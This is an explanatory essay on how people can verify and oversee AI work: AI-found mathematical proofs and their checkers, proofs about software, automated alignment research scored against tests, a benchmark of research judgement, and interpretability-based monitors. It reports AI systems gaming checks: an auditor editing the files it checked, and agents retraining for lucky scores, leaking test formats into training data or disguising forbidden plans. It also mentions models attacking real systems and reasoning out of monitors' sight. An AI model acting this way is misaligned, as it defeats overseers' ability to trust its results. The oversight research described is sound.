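Claude models found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, under close human supervision, wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, and con-leche's own proof. Sutherland also used Claude to run his checks. An overseer who distrusted Claude would have to rely mainly on other evidence. People wrote nanoda and Lean's official kernel, which also accepted the proof, and dozens of volunteers compiled the 17 million lines themselves and got identical raw files. The final checks used that raw file, which contains no code that could run, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere with the checkers. Bai and colleagues had no such barrier at first, and their auditor edited the files it was supposed to check.

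The checkers failed to accept some valid steps. Older versions of con-leche declined the whole proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, and another program ran out of time on 5 of the 175,187 files. Newer versions solved the first problem, and a higher time limit solved the second. False rejections like these delay a check by a few hours.

### Proof without understanding

The communities that certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas, so they knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why.

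Many mathematicians dislike this. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

A reliable check can also help people simplify a proof. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI had formalised a proof about the densest way to pack balls in 24-dimensional space. The formal proof had about 500,000 lines, and later pruning reduced it to about 200,000, according to Hales. Anyone who simplifies a formal proof can rerun the checker to find out immediately whether they broke it, but with an explanation of a neural network, they usually can't tell whether the part they left out mattered.

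An overseer would not need understanding if a proof established exactly the property they cared about. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines, but nobody has written a similarly short definition of a complete explanation of a language model. The proofs about small networks concern the networks' accuracy or how closely a circuit matches them.

### Software with proved limits

Software is closer to the overseer's problem, because people run it and attackers look for its flaws. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do, says language models are making it feasible to prove properties of software on a much larger scale. Trying to prove that code is safe can also expose bugs, because no one can prove that faulty code is safe. De Moura writes that the bug behind the false Collatz disproof would have been found when someone tried to finish verifying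 lean4lean, another Lean checker with the same bug.

Such proofs have limits. Suppose one shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that they do only one thing at a time. Under those conditions, an attacker can't have hidden even a one-in-a-billion input that causes such a crash. But a longer input might cause one, as might a program that uses the library differently. The proof also doesn't rule out a backdoor that leaks a password without a memory error. As with Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesis machines, someone has to state each kind of harm precisely before anyone can prove that it won't happen.

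### Alignment research with a score

Most AI research has no proofs, but some of it has numerical results that anyone can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public tests can detect, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train these failures out of small open models.

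Five agents worked on each failure at once, for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score on each test was

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. If a method scored 0.5 on two tests and 0 on a third, its overall score was 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving some tests and ignoring the rest.

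The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on an extra test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that optimised for a single test didn't find methods that worked more generally, so the variety of tests evidently mattered a lot.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

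Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted 30 ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the researchers were easy to beat there. The result is strong evidence that agents can search well when their attempts are scored, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

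The score had to be protected against cheating. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change afterwards. Copies of Claude read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules or didn't match the description. A later search through the agents' work, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three. Others copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of those got near the top, and no cheating attempt became the chosen method for any failure.

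Those agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and Claude was both the author and the monitor. The repeated attempts are also a real example of how an author can defeat a noisy check without lying.

Another check was too weak to catch much. The researchers tested each model's maths, knowledge and ability to follow instructions to make sure that training hadn't damaged its general abilities. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, and in five it fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Every method still passed, because with about 200 questions the test could reliably detect only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the test rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. An overseer who saw only "pass" would probably have assumed that they were unchanged.

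Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. A weaker overseer can apparently direct a stronger model's training if it has a usable score. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and such an audit can't measure failures nobody has thought to look for.

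### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers often have to choose a project before there is anything to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of proposals, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The models had to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

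The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Chance would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the best at other work.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed with the labels 77% of the time. This somewhat overstates how often researchers agree, because the test contains only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and that the researchers felt confident about. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and without that selection. The discussions helped partly because some researchers had misread a proposal the first time.

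However, their method compares scores that different people gave to different proposals, which adds some disagreement. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. If so, better instructions or training might close part of the gap.

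But agreement with experts is a weak standard here too, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The experts may also share blind spots. Carlsmith worried most about handing over research that people judge only by argument, and here the models often disagreed with the experts, who also disagreed a good deal with each other.

These results give little reason to let a model judge explanations. Deciding whether an experiment could expose a false explanation is much more like comparing two proposals than like checking a Lean proof. Once someone has chosen good experiments, models can run them, and AI agents' success with the ten alignment failures suggests they would run a great many.

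### What Anthropic uses its tools for

Anthropic has to decide how far to trust its interpretability tools while it trains and sells new models, and this need is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

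Lindsey's team uses its tools to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, for example when Claude models attacked real computer systems. In such cases the researchers already know what the model did, so they can compare a suggested cause with the records of what happened, or change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. A false lead wastes time, as happened with the descriptions from natural language autoencoders.

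Monitoring is harder, because the tool has to detect a problem before anyone knows there is one. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
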